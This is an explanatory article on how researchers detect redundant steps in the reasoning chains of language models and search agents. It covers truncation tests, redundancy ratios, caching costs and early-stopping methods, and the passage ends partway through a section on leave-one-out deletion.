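# Detecting Redundant Steps in the Reasoning of Language Models and Search Agents

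## Steps, hops and what makes one redundant

Before answering a hard question, a large language model generates intermediate reasoning, called its reasoning chain. The chain for a single competition problem can exceed ten thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. A search agent is a language model that alternates this reasoning with calls to a search engine or a page-reading tool, sometimes over dozens of turns, before it answers. Models and search agents often take steps that use tokens, time and money without improving the answer. Researchers call these steps redundant and have devised a range of tests to find them.

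The tests detect different kinds of redundancy. A step can be redundant because the answer didn't depend on it, it repeated an earlier step, it found nothing useful, or the model already had the result. These properties often occur together, but not always, and some of the disagreement between detection methods comes from treating them as the same property.

### The loop of a search agent

A search agent starts from a prompt that contains the question, instructions and a description of the available tools. The model writes a thought and then a tool call, such as a search query. Software outside the model runs the query and appends the result to the text so far. The model reads the whole text again, writes its next thought, and either makes another call or gives an answer. Most systems set a maximum number of rounds.

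The full record of a run is its trajectory. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant or Necessary?*, a paper that introduces a set of agent runs with labelled steps, write it as the user's question q followed by a series of triples:

τ = { q, (r₀, a₀, o₀), (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (r_T, a_T, o_T) }

Here r is the reasoning, a the action (usually a tool call) and o the observation that comes back. One triple is one step. A pure reasoning chain has no actions or observations to mark the boundaries, so researchers must divide the text themselves, by sentence, by paragraph or at the points where the model changes its approach. This choice affects which steps count as redundant. If a long paragraph contains one necessary inference and four restatements of it, the whole paragraph counts as a necessary step, while a finer division may separate out the restatements as redundant steps.

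The following trajectory is an invented example for all the tests. The question is which party the 6th governor of Hawaii, who passed global-warming bills, belonged to.

1. The agent searches for the 6th governor of Hawaii. The result names Linda Lingle.
2. The agent runs the same search in different words. The same passage comes back.
3. The agent searches for Lingle's party. The result is Republican.
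4. The agent searches for Lingle's climate bills. The result confirms that she passed them.
5. The agent searches for the party of her successor, Neil Abercrombie. The result is Democratic.
6. The agent goes over its findings once more in thought, without a tool call, and answers "Republican".

The answer is correct and took six steps. A reader will probably feel at once that six is too many, but may not know which ones to remove.

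### Hops

A hop is a step that links one fact to the next fact needed. *VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 600 image-based questions that call for long searches, uses a stricter definition to compare the difficulty of several benchmarks. It counts a transition as a hop only if it introduces a new entity, attribute, relation or intermediate conclusion that a later step or the final answer requires. A tool call, such as cropping an image, rewording a query or opening a webpage, counts only if it adds task-relevant evidence, and several attempts that recover the same evidence count once.

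By this definition, the Hawaii run has two clear hops, from the office to Lingle and from Lingle to her party. The reworded search adds none. The search on Abercrombie introduces a new fact, but nothing later requires it. The climate search is harder to classify. It only confirms the bills, which the question already gives as a condition, but an annotator who thinks the answer requires that confirmation as an intermediate conclusion could still count a third hop. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test of whether search agents decline questions that have no answer, uses a narrower definition, in which a hop is a real-world relation from one entity on the path to the next and counts only if the wording of the question requires a solver to use it.

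Hops and steps therefore do not correspond one to one. In the *VistaHop* experiments, the annotated paths averaged 14.92 hops per question, while the agents, with all tools available, averaged 7.96 calls. According to He and colleagues, an agent may make some hops from memory and collect several pieces of evidence from a single retrieval. Most runs also ended in a wrong answer, so part of the gap must be hops that the agents never made. The reverse mismatch appeared when the researchers raised their best-performing model's limit from 10 rounds to 16. Its average number of calls rose from 8.83 to 12.03, but its accuracy fell from 26.33% to 25.50%, which they attribute to redundant calls and noisier context.

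### Four questions behind one word

Anyone who calls a step redundant is answering at least one of four questions.

- Would the answer survive without the step?
- Did the step repeat earlier content?
- Did it bring new evidence?
- Did the model already know the result?

Hu and colleagues judge a step by whether the task still succeeds without it. Let Z(τ) equal 1 if a trajectory τ completes its task and 0 if it does not. A step t is redundant when Z(τ) = 1 and the trajectory without t, everything else unchanged, also gives 1. This definition is causal, so applying it strictly requires knowing what would have happened without the step. It also applies only to successful runs, so it cannot identify any wasted steps in failed ones.

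Repetition is easier to observe because software can compare each step with the record before it while the run is still going on, without knowing the correct answer. The comparison can look for a match in the query, the returned text, or the content of a thought, and this choice affects which steps count as repeats. Exact query matching would flag an agent's retry after a network error, even though the retry may be the step that finds the answer. It would miss the repetition in the Hawaii run, where the wording of the query changed but the returned passage stayed the same.

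Deciding whether a search brought new evidence requires a standard for what counts as evidence as well as what counts as new. For example, the party of Lingle's successor is new to the record, but it doesn't help answer the question. In some benchmarks, people mark in advance which documents support the answer, and a search counts as productive if it reaches one of those documents for the first time. This standard can undervalue a result that doesn't support the answer but suggests a better query.

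A step can be redundant for one model but not for another, depending on what each already knows. A search for Lingle's party may be unnecessary for a large model that learned the fact in training but necessary for a small one that did not. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which examines whether search agents find answers or only verify what they already know, describes one way to tell whether an agent already knew an answer. It builds a search index from the document library of *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of difficult research questions, leaving out every document that supports the answers, so that only irrelevant and superficially similar documents remain. An agent that still answers correctly has most likely relied on memory.

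The search for Lingle's party shows how much the verdicts on a single step can differ. The search repeats nothing, retrieves the only evidence that states the answer, and is the second hop. But if the model already knew her party, it would give the same answer without the search. In that case, the search is wasteful if the user needs only the word "Republican", but not if they need a source for it.

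### Wrong steps, failed steps and checks

Three other cases resemble redundancy, and a test that confuses them with it will give bad advice to an agent.

A failed step is one in which the tool returns an error. Deleting it afterwards does not change the answer. But the agent could not have predicted an error such as a network timeout, and an agent trained never to take steps that might fail would hardly search at all. The remedy is more reliable tools and sensible limits on retries.

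A wrong step introduces a false claim or pursues the wrong object. If the agent in the Hawaii run had mistaken Abercrombie for the 6th governor, removing that step would have improved the answer, whereas removing a redundant step leaves the answer unchanged. Some wrong steps are also useful, because ruling out a candidate narrows the search. Hu and colleagues group several of these cases together in their annotation guide for customer-service agents, which lists four types of redundant step: abnormal (the call fails by accident), duplicated (same tool, arguments and output as an earlier step), incorrect (the tool is irrelevant or cannot run properly) and exploratory. Their example of an exploratory step is an agent that must cancel flight FA-1003 and also looks up FA-1002. Grouping these types is reasonable for measuring compute, since every such step consumes tokens, but it is too coarse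 for deciding what an agent should do differently, because a duplicate was avoidable at the time and an exploratory lookup may not have been.

A useful check that leaves the answer unchanged is the hardest case to judge. Suppose an agent's provisional answer is wrong with probability p, a check catches the error with probability d, and a corrected answer is worth V. The check is worth making whenever p·d·V exceeds the value of the time and compute it uses. If p is 0.1, at least nine checks in ten will leave the answer unchanged and look superfluous in hindsight, although the policy of checking may be sound. The search for Lingle's climate bills is such a check. Hawaii had territorial governors before it became a state in 1959, so an agent could start the count in the wrong place, and checking the condition about the bills would expose the mistake. The final review of the findings in step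 6 is a weaker check because it consults no new source and can catch only errors of reasoning.

### What an extra search costs

A redundant thought uses roughly the compute needed to write it, but a redundant search uses more compute than reading its result once, because the agent rereads its whole context, including that result, at every later turn.

Suppose each search adds b tokens to the context. After k searches the agent reads kb tokens of results before it writes its next step, so a run with n searches reads

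b(1 + 2 + … + n) = b · n(n + 1)/2

tokens of results in total. In *BrowseComp-Plus* the search tool returns five results, each cut to its first 512 tokens, which makes b equal to 2,560. Thirty searches then mean about 1.19 million input tokens read, and twenty mean about 0.54 million. A third fewer searches saves about 55%. Timing matters too. In a run of thirty searches the agent reads the first result thirty times, for 76,800 tokens, and the last result once. The calculation leaves out the instructions, the agent's own thoughts and the text of its queries, all of which also accumulate or recur.

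Providers reduce this growth by caching. When a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses the stored computation for that part and charges less for it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times that price on most models and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 for cache writes and $1 for cached input, the same ratios as for most Anthropic models. At a base price of $10 per million tokens, and if every reread comes from the cache, the search results in the example cost the following.

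| Input pricing | 30 searches | 20 searches | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $11.90 | $5.38 | 54.8% |
| Writes at 1.25×, reads at 0.1× | $2.07 | $1.13 | 45.7% |
| Writes at 1.25×, reads at 0.025× | $1.24 | $0.76 | 38.5% |

Caching removes most of the bill, and with it most of the dollars that a shorter run can save. The percentage saved also falls. As rereading becomes cheaper, the bill approaches the charge for storing each result once, which is proportional to the number of searches. The saving from a third fewer searches therefore falls towards a third of the bill.

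Measurements on real agents show a large discount from caching, but its source varies. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, ran web-research agents on four models and found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. Most of the saving came from caching a fixed 10,000-token block of instructions at the start of every prompt. Caching the search results as well made little further difference, partly because the instructions were large relative to the results in their set-up. At the other extreme, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, examined coding agents that passed the full history unchanged into every round. In their case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading was the largest cost in every phase, even at the discounted price, because there was so much text to reread.

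Not every token gets the discount. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different users, 68% of the agents' input tokens were cached. The match must be exact from the first token onwards, and small programming choices can break it. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 caching faults that developers had repaired in ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of the faults produced no error message. In one project, a timestamp at the top of the instructions changed with every call, so each call cost full price even though the agent otherwise worked normally.

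Because of the exact-match rule, any change to earlier text invalidates the cache from that point on, so deleting a useless result partway through a run can cost more than keeping it. Skipping the search avoids this problem. If an agent with twenty cached results deletes the first, it must store the other nineteen again. At standard rates, this costs as much as 60,800 ordinary input tokens, whereas rereading all twenty would have cost as much as 5,120. Each later turn then saves the equivalent of 256 tokens, so the deletion saves money overall only after more than 200 further turns.

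### Listed prices and actual costs

The number of tokens a system uses can affect its cost more than the price per token. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well listed prices predict what users pay. They ran eight reasoning models on the same tasks and computed the cost of each query as input tokens times input price plus output tokens times output price. Output tokens included thinking tokens, the part of the reasoning chain that providers bill for but often do not show. For every pair of models on each task, they checked whether the model with the lower listed price (input price plus output price) also cost less.

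Models with lower listed prices often cost more to use. In the first version of their study, from March 2026, Chen and colleagues found this in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%) across nine tasks in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Their May 2026 revision covered twelve tasks, including some for agents, and the cheaper-listed model cost more in 32% of comparisons, by up to 28 times. Gemini 3 Flash was listed at 80% less than GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more over all the tasks.

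To explain the cost differences, Chen and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each factor with its average marginal effect. Thinking tokens and the number of turns contributed most. On the same query, one model could use ten times as many thinking tokens or turns as another. In a simpler test in the March version, setting the price of thinking tokens to zero reduced the average number of reversals per task from 6.1 to 1.8. Thinking tokens also varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when the same model repeated the same query.

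Using more tokens does not necessarily mean wasting them. Moon (2026) notes that *The Price of Thinking* ran each model at one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality, so a more expensive model's extra tokens may sometimes have produced a better answer. Bai and colleagues offer more direct evidence because they compared runs of the same model on the same problem. They ran each coding agent four times on each of 500 software problems and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and the expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. This does not prove that the repetition was useless, since an agent in difficulty has reason to look twice, but it suggests that much of the additional spending did little to improve accuracy.

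In the price study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash used a similar method on a competition problem about a lottery, and both reached the correct answer, 116. GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, which made the nominally cheaper model 2.5 times as expensive on that problem. These totals do not establish that Gemini 3 Flash could have solved the problem with 461 tokens. To learn how much of its chain was superfluous, one would have to find the point after which its answer no longer changed.

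## Cutting a chain short to see when its answer is settled

Researchers use the truncation test to find where a chain's answer is settled. They stop the chain at successive points and make the model give an answer, called a forced answer, at each one. On the simplest reading, the earliest stop that gives a correct forced answer shows how much of the chain the model needed. The test produces some of the highest published estimates of redundancy.

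### The redundancy ratio

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) divide the chain into steps at blank lines and before sentences that open with words such as "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively". They then merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it. A chain of N steps has N prefixes (step 1 alone, steps 1 and 2, and so on up to the whole chain). After each prefix, they insert the marker that ends the model's thinking and the opening words of a final answer, so the model has to fill in the answer at once. They then compare that answer with the known correct one.

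Let k* be the smallest k for which the forced answer after steps 1 to k is correct. The redundancy ratio is

ρ = 1 − k*/N

If a chain has 20 steps and the forced answer is first correct after step 4, the ratio is 0.8.

The same calculation works for the Hawaii trajectory. If the agent does not remember Lingle's party, it can only guess when it has to answer after step 1 or step 2. After step 3 it has read that she is a Republican, so k* is 3 and the ratio is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The test counts steps 4 to 6 as redundant, including the check on the climate bills. Because it only removes steps from the end of a run, it counts steps 1 to 3 as necessary, including the duplicate search at step 2. Detecting that duplicate requires a test that removes steps from the middle.

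An agent that remembers Lingle's party can answer as soon as it has her name. Then k* is 1 and the ratio is 0.83, even though the trajectory is identical. A lucky guess after step 1 would have the same effect, which is quite possible with only two major parties to choose from.

### One step was often enough

Zhai and colleagues tested four models with visible reasoning: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's output. Each model attempted 60 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, which are rated from level 1 to level 5 in difficulty. Three attempts per problem produced 2,520 chains, and the researchers measured only the 1,880 that ended in a correct answer.

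| Model | Problems | Mean steps | Median k* | Ratio, model's own forced answer | Ratio, outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
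| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

The average ratio ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations, the median k* was 1, so in at least half of those chains the model could answer correctly after its first step. Counting words instead of steps changed the ratio by less than five percentage points in every case. Zhai and colleagues attribute the excess to training rewards that depend on a correct answer and do not penalize length.

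The outside reader was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that does not produce long reasoning chains. Given the problem and the same prefixes, it usually needed more of the chain to reach the correct answer. The ratio fell to between 31% and 60%.

A smaller share of the chain could be cut on harder problems. Between level 1 and level 5 of MATH-500, the ratio fell from 73.1% to 46.1% for R1-Distill-7B and by 10 to 13 points for the other three models. R1's ratio first rose from 71.5% at level 1 to 74.9% at level 3, then dropped to 58.9% at level 5. The prefix that R1 needed grew from an average of 1.6 steps to 19.0. Zhai and colleagues say that total length grew even faster, but that would have raised the ratio, so the prefix must have grown proportionally faster than the whole chain.

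### What a correct forced answer proves

A clear advantage of truncation over other ways of cutting up a chain is that the model could have produced every prefix, since it could have stopped after any step. Zhai and colleagues also tried keeping only the end of the chain. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% was enough to recover the answer every time, because the end of a chain usually restates the answer. This does not show that the first 95% was unnecessary, since the model presumably could not have written the ending without it.

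A model that answers correctly when forced to stop after step 1 may have been able to answer before writing anything. Zhai and colleagues' definition starts at k = 1, and they report no control in which the model answers from an empty chain. When k* is 1, their data therefore don't show whether the first step helped or the problem needed no written reasoning. The problems in both benchmarks have been public since 2021, so a model may also have seen some of the answers in training.

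*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) did include the empty chain in its tests of five models that reason about images. The first correct forced answer often came before any reasoning. One model, DualMind-VLM, scored 82.9% on a set of questions about diagrams when it had to answer immediately and 83.3% with its full chain. The gap was wider on visual mathematics problems, where it scored 40.1% and 49.7%. Zhai and colleagues used different models and questions, but these results show that the control missing from their study could matter a great deal.

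Two of Zhai and colleagues' examples show why. In one, R1 wrote 86 steps to find the domain of log x². Step 1 worked out that x can be anything except 0, which is the answer, and the other 85 steps repeated that reasoning. In the other, R1 wrote 141 steps to count seating arrangements around a circular table, and k* was again 1. Step 1 only set up the method of counting, so to get the right number from there, a model had to do the counting without writing it down or remember the result. The two chains have almost the same ratio, 98.8% and 99.3%, but only the first chain's step 1 contained the answer. This ambiguity also affects researchers who use truncation to test faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

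Zhai and colleagues left the model little room to reason in its forced answer, because their prompt had already opened the box for the final answer and they capped the reply at 64 tokens. Without such a limit, a model can move its reasoning into the answer. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) cut Qwen3-32B's thinking short on problems from AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, and let it write its answer freely. It wrote 5,803 tokens of answer after 1,000 tokens of thinking, and 3,563 after 2,000. Accuracy was 56.7% both times. Counting only thinking tokens would have shown a saving from the earlier cut, even though it made the whole response longer (6,803 tokens rather than 5,563).

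The outside reader, GPT-4o-mini, does not resolve the question. It was told to rely only on the reasoning provided, but it also saw the problem and may have solved some of it unaided. The difference between the two readers is largest for Qwen3, at 57 to 60 points. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style, but it may also just be better than GPT-4o-mini at solving these problems without help. Forcing both models to answer from an empty chain would help to separate these explanations.

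The ratio also depends on chain length more than it appears to. Because k* is at least 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 − 1/N. R1-Distill-7B averaged 5.5 steps on GSM8K, so its ceiling there is about 82%. Qwen3 averaged 61.6 steps on MATH-500, which gives a ceiling of about 98%. On GSM8K, Qwen3's mean k* was 1.1, so k* was 1 for nearly all its chains, and its ratio of 90.6% mostly reflects how many more steps it wrote after that.

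Leaving out wrong answers removes many of the longest chains. On MATH-500, the share of chains removed ranged from 23% for R1 to 42% for R1-Distill-7B. Among the longest tenth of responses, only 44.4% of R1's and 24.4% of R1-Distill-7B's were correct. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, also reports that incorrect answers often come with longer chains than correct ones. The ratio therefore describes only the problems that a model can solve and doesn't measure how much of a failed chain was wasted.

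To check how they divided the chains, the researchers varied the minimum length of a step from 6 to 24 words. R1's ratio on MATH-500 stayed between 75.7% and 76.3%, so the choice of minimum evidently matters little. A smaller doubt is that the main result for the same model and benchmark is 69.0%, and the paper does not explain the difference of about seven points.

### Other ways to locate the answer

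Researchers can also look for where the answer first appears in the chain, instead of forcing one. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) did this for three models on MATH-500. More than half of the correct responses continued after the step that first contained the correct answer. In one example, the model derived the answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. *DyCon* (2026), a method for controlling reasoning length, uses a model judge to find the earliest step with the correct answer in each chain. The position of this step varied widely between problems, so no single cut-off would suit them all.

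The stated answer is a more conservative measure than the forced answer, because the model may be able to produce a result before it writes one down. In the seating problem, the forced answer was correct after step 1, but the number appeared in the text only later.

Both approaches need the correct answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses the model's own final answer and finds the first trial answer that matches it. Across five models and five benchmarks, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after that point. The measure also works on chains that end in a wrong answer, since it only compares the model's own answers. Because it needs a finished chain, it can show that a model could have stopped earlier, but only after the fact.

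All these measures cover only what follows the answer. *ENTRA* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model will look efficient if it delays its answer until near the end, however much padding it wrote beforehand. The duplicate search in the Hawaii run is a small example of this. If the agent had repeated that search ten times before looking up Lingle's party, its redundancy ratio would have fallen.

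### Chains that abandon the right answer

A correct forced answer can also be temporary. Suppose a chain of ten steps gives the correct answer after step 2, wrong answers after steps 3 to 6, and the correct answer again from step 7 on. Then k* is 2 and the ratio is 0.8. But the answer is not settled until step 7, and a ratio based on that step would be 0.3.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), a study of the structure of reasoning chains, describes models that drop a correct answer, explore other routes and later return to it. It argues that the return makes the answer considerably more credible, much as two independent derivations would. If so, the steps in between were useful even though the ratio counts them as redundant.

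Temporary answers can also make one of Zhai and colleagues' shortcuts less accurate. For chains of more than 30 steps, they tested only about 30 evenly spaced stops, which they estimate lowers the ratio by at most 3.3 points. This estimate assumes that a correct answer stays correct at least until the next tested stop. If it becomes wrong sooner, the test can miss the first correct point and place k* much too late.

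Zhai and colleagues leave out chains in which the model never returns to the correct answer and so ends with a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues set out to count these chains. They call it verbose overthinking when the model keeps reasoning after a correct answer and still ends correctly, and harmful overthinking when it reaches a correct answer but ends with a wrong one. In their test, they stop the chain at every line break and add a sentence saying that the model has suddenly found the answer.

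The test used two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, with problems from AIME 2025 and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and questions | No reasoning | Full chain | Stopped at first correct answer | Correct answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |
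| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |

The first three columns give accuracy. The last gives the share of questions on which the model had a correct answer at some stop but finished with a wrong one. It equals the difference between the two columns before it, because stopping at the ideal point would correct exactly those questions. For Qwen3 on AIME 2025, the ideal stop would also have cut the average chain from 372.5 lines to 29.9. Accuracy without reasoning is low on hard problems, so most correct answers there depend on the chain.

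No real system could reach the figures in the third column, since finding the ideal stopping point requires knowing the correct answer. The figures also overstate how often a model had solved the problem. A chain of several hundred lines produces several hundred forced answers, and only one has to be correct for the problem to count as solved. On a multiple-choice question, a model that keeps switching answers will probably give the right one at some point.

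Caldarella and colleagues reply that chance cannot be the main explanation. In their image experiments, harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), whereas random fluctuation would produce the opposite pattern. The comparison would be stronger if the two groups of questions were equally difficult. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess is very unlikely to succeed, but a model considering several plausible candidates can still reach the right one without a good reason to stop there.

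To find out what goes wrong after a chain's last correct prefix, the researchers gave a model judge 4,842 chains from the image experiments with that prefix marked. The judge classified the error that followed as a misreading of the image, a miscalculation or an error of logic. Miscalculation was not the most common error for any combination of model and benchmark. In one chain about a food web, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, although it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

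Correct answers became less stable as the chains went on. About 100 steps after the first correct answer, the probability that the forced answer was still correct had fallen to around 0.2. But chains in the image experiments averaged fewer than 50 lines on every benchmark, so this figure comes from unusually long chains, probably on the hardest questions.

### Stopping without the correct answer

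A system that stops reasoning early must rely on signs visible while the model is writing. The simplest option is a fixed length limit. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes other methods, which use a second model as a detector or collect trial answers at the boundaries between steps.

One sign that a chain's remaining steps are redundant is that its answer has stopped changing. Zhai and colleagues tested a crude version of this by ending R1's chain as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This removed 68% of the words, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. R1 often restates an intermediate result before it does the last calculation, so the rule ended chains before R1 had calculated the answer.

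Forced trial answers are more reliable than numbers picked out of the text. Caldarella and colleagues stopped a chain once its trial answer had stayed the same for a set number of consecutive steps. When they required five steps, the average chain in their image experiments shrank from 17.2 lines to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. When they required two, the average chain shrank to 5.1 lines and accuracy fell to 63.2%. A wrong answer can also stay the same for several steps, and stopping there removes the chance to correct it.

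The researchers also report that early stopping increased harmful overthinking, from 10.1% of questions to 18.4% with a setting of five. Adding accuracy to the harmful rate gives the share of questions on which the model was correct at any point, which is 76.6% for the full chains and 82.7% for the shortened ones. But a shortened chain is only the beginning of a full chain, so the share for shortened chains cannot be higher. The two harmful rates must come from different chains or different calculations, so they do not show that stopping early makes models abandon more correct answers.

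*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He et al., 2026) names two existing detectors, Dynasor and DEER. Dynasor stops the reasoning when consecutive trial answers agree. DEER waits for a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm", makes the model produce a trial answer, and stops the reasoning if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability.

#### The reasoning completion point

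Wei and colleagues divide a chain into three stages. In the first, the model has explored too little, and both its forced answers and its accuracy are poor. In the second, accuracy improves, and the model makes up for missing thought by writing longer answers. In the third, the answers are short and accuracy is stable. The reasoning completion point is the boundary between the second and third stages, and it usually comes when the model has worked through the problem once and given a definite answer. Wei and colleagues do not try to stop at the first correct answer, because a model interrupted that early may write a long answer to compensate.

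Their detector watches the marker that ends the model's thinking. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The end marker normally ranks first only when the model actually stops, but its rank rises rapidly as the chain nears the completion point. To find a usable pattern, Wei and colleagues labelled completion points in MATH-500 chains, partly by hand, and trained a decision-tree program on the marker's rank at the current sentence and the five before it. They then reduced the program to four simple rules. The system ends the thinking when the marker is

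- among the 5 most probable tokens;
- among the top 10, after ranking within the top 50, 100 and 1,000 at the previous one, two and three sentences;
- among the top 20 for three sentences in a row; or
- among the top 50 for six sentences in a row.

The following results are averages for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the hardest subset of GPQA.

| Method | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 14,259 | 65.2% |
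| Completion-point rules | 8,052 | 66.7% |
| DEER | 13,222 | 66.5% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 8,702 | 56.7% |
| No thinking | 4,676 | 30.4% |

The rules saved 44% of the tokens, the largest saving reported in the published version of *The Evolution of Thought* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2026). For three larger Qwen3 models, they saved between 24% and 40%. Accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.5 points across the four models. On Qwen3-8B, the fixed limit used slightly more tokens than the rules and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, which shows how important it is to choose the stopping point separately for each problem.

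Cutting a chain short can raise accuracy partly because some chains never end by themselves. Qwen3-32B went into endless loops of reflection on 6.67% of the AIME 2025 questions, and it could answer some of them once the loop was stopped. Wei and colleagues checked errors on GPQA by hand and found that most arose during later reflection, after a correct first inference. This supports Caldarella and colleagues' finding that further reasoning leads models to abandon correct answers.

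The rules still stop later than they could. Wei and colleagues located all the completion points for Qwen3-32B with the help of manual checks. Stopping at those points on AIME 2024 would have reduced token use to 63% of the original, but the rules reduced it only to 84%. The method also needs token probabilities, so whoever runs the model can use it, but a customer who receives only the text usually can't.

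#### Comparing several continuations

SAGE, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, also relies on the end marker, but it follows several chains at once. It keeps m partial chains and samples 2m possible next steps for each. It then scores every extended chain by the average log-probability of its tokens,

Φ = (1/k) · Σ log p(yᵢ)

where k is the number of tokens so far and p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token i. A chain scores well if the model found its wording likely throughout. SAGE keeps the m best chains and repeats the process. In its simplest form, it stops as soon as one of the sampled steps ends with the end marker.

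On 100 MATH-500 problems, with m set to 4, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 92% accuracy with responses averaging 2,655 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for ordinary sampling. Some shortening is inevitable, because sampling more continuations gives the end marker more chances to appear. Huang and colleagues tested this with a version that searched token by token. When it ranked candidates only by the probability of the newest token, responses fell to 2,129 tokens but accuracy fell to 79%. When it ranked them by the whole chain, accuracy was 92% at 2,609 tokens, so the gain in accuracy comes from the choice of chain.

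The experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the claim that, among several possible chains, those the model gives a high average probability tend to be short and correct. This is narrower than their conclusion that models implicitly know when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this.

The token counts also cover only the chain that SAGE returns. With m at 4, it can sample up to 32 steps for every round of reasoning, so it may generate far more text than it saves. Its main use is in training, where it supplies short, successful examples. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SAGE supplying two of every eight sampled responses. The model's average response on AIME 2025 fell from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, and its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%. The same training without SAGE reached the same accuracy with 13,981 tokens, so ordinary training accounted for more than half of the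 reduction. With a different training algorithm, SAGE brought the length down to 9,183 tokens. The paper records a 1.3-point drop in accuracy for that run, though The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports no loss.

#### Entropy as a measure of repetition

ENTRA, the method of Cai and colleagues, has no stopping rule. It trains the model to repeat itself less, and so it can act on repetition anywhere in the chain, including before the answer. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens:

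H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

Here p(t) is the fraction of the text's tokens that are t. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of tokens gives a score between 0 and 1. An eight-word text scores 1 if every word is different and 1/3 if it uses only two words, four times each.

A good derivation has to repeat some things, such as the quantities in the problem. ENTRA therefore first estimates the importance of each token from the probability the model gave it and the attention it receives from later tokens. It then rewards the model for high entropy in all but the most important 20% of tokens.

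Cai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way and tested them on mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Reasoning became 38% to 54% shorter on average, and average accuracy rose or fell by at most about half a point. It is uncertain how much of the shortening comes from less repetition. Long texts inevitably reuse common words, so the score tends to fall with length, and the reward partly penalizes length. The reward, as the paper defines it, also has no term for a correct answer. Training lasted only 200 steps and included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which may have helped preserve accuracy.

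## Deleting a step and rerunning the search

Leave-one-out deletion can detect the duplicate search at step 2 of the Hawaii trajectory, which truncation misses. It removes a single step from anywhere in the run, keeps the rest and checks whether the answer is still correct. A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), writes the effect of an event e in a trajectory τ as

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e)

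where U is a score for how well the run did. An effect of zero suggests that the event was redundant, as in Hu and colleagues' definition.

After deleting a step, researchers can handle the later steps in two ways. In frozen deletion, they leave those steps exactly as the model wrote them. In replay, they discard them and let the model generate new ones. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same step is redundant.

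### Keeping the later steps or replaying them

In the Hawaii run, the agent learns Linda Lingle's name at step 1, sees it again at step 2 and uses it at step 3 to search for her party. Suppose a researcher deletes steps 1 and 2 and freezes the others. The frozen query still contains the name that the deleted steps supplied, so the search engine returns the same passage and the answer is still "Republican".

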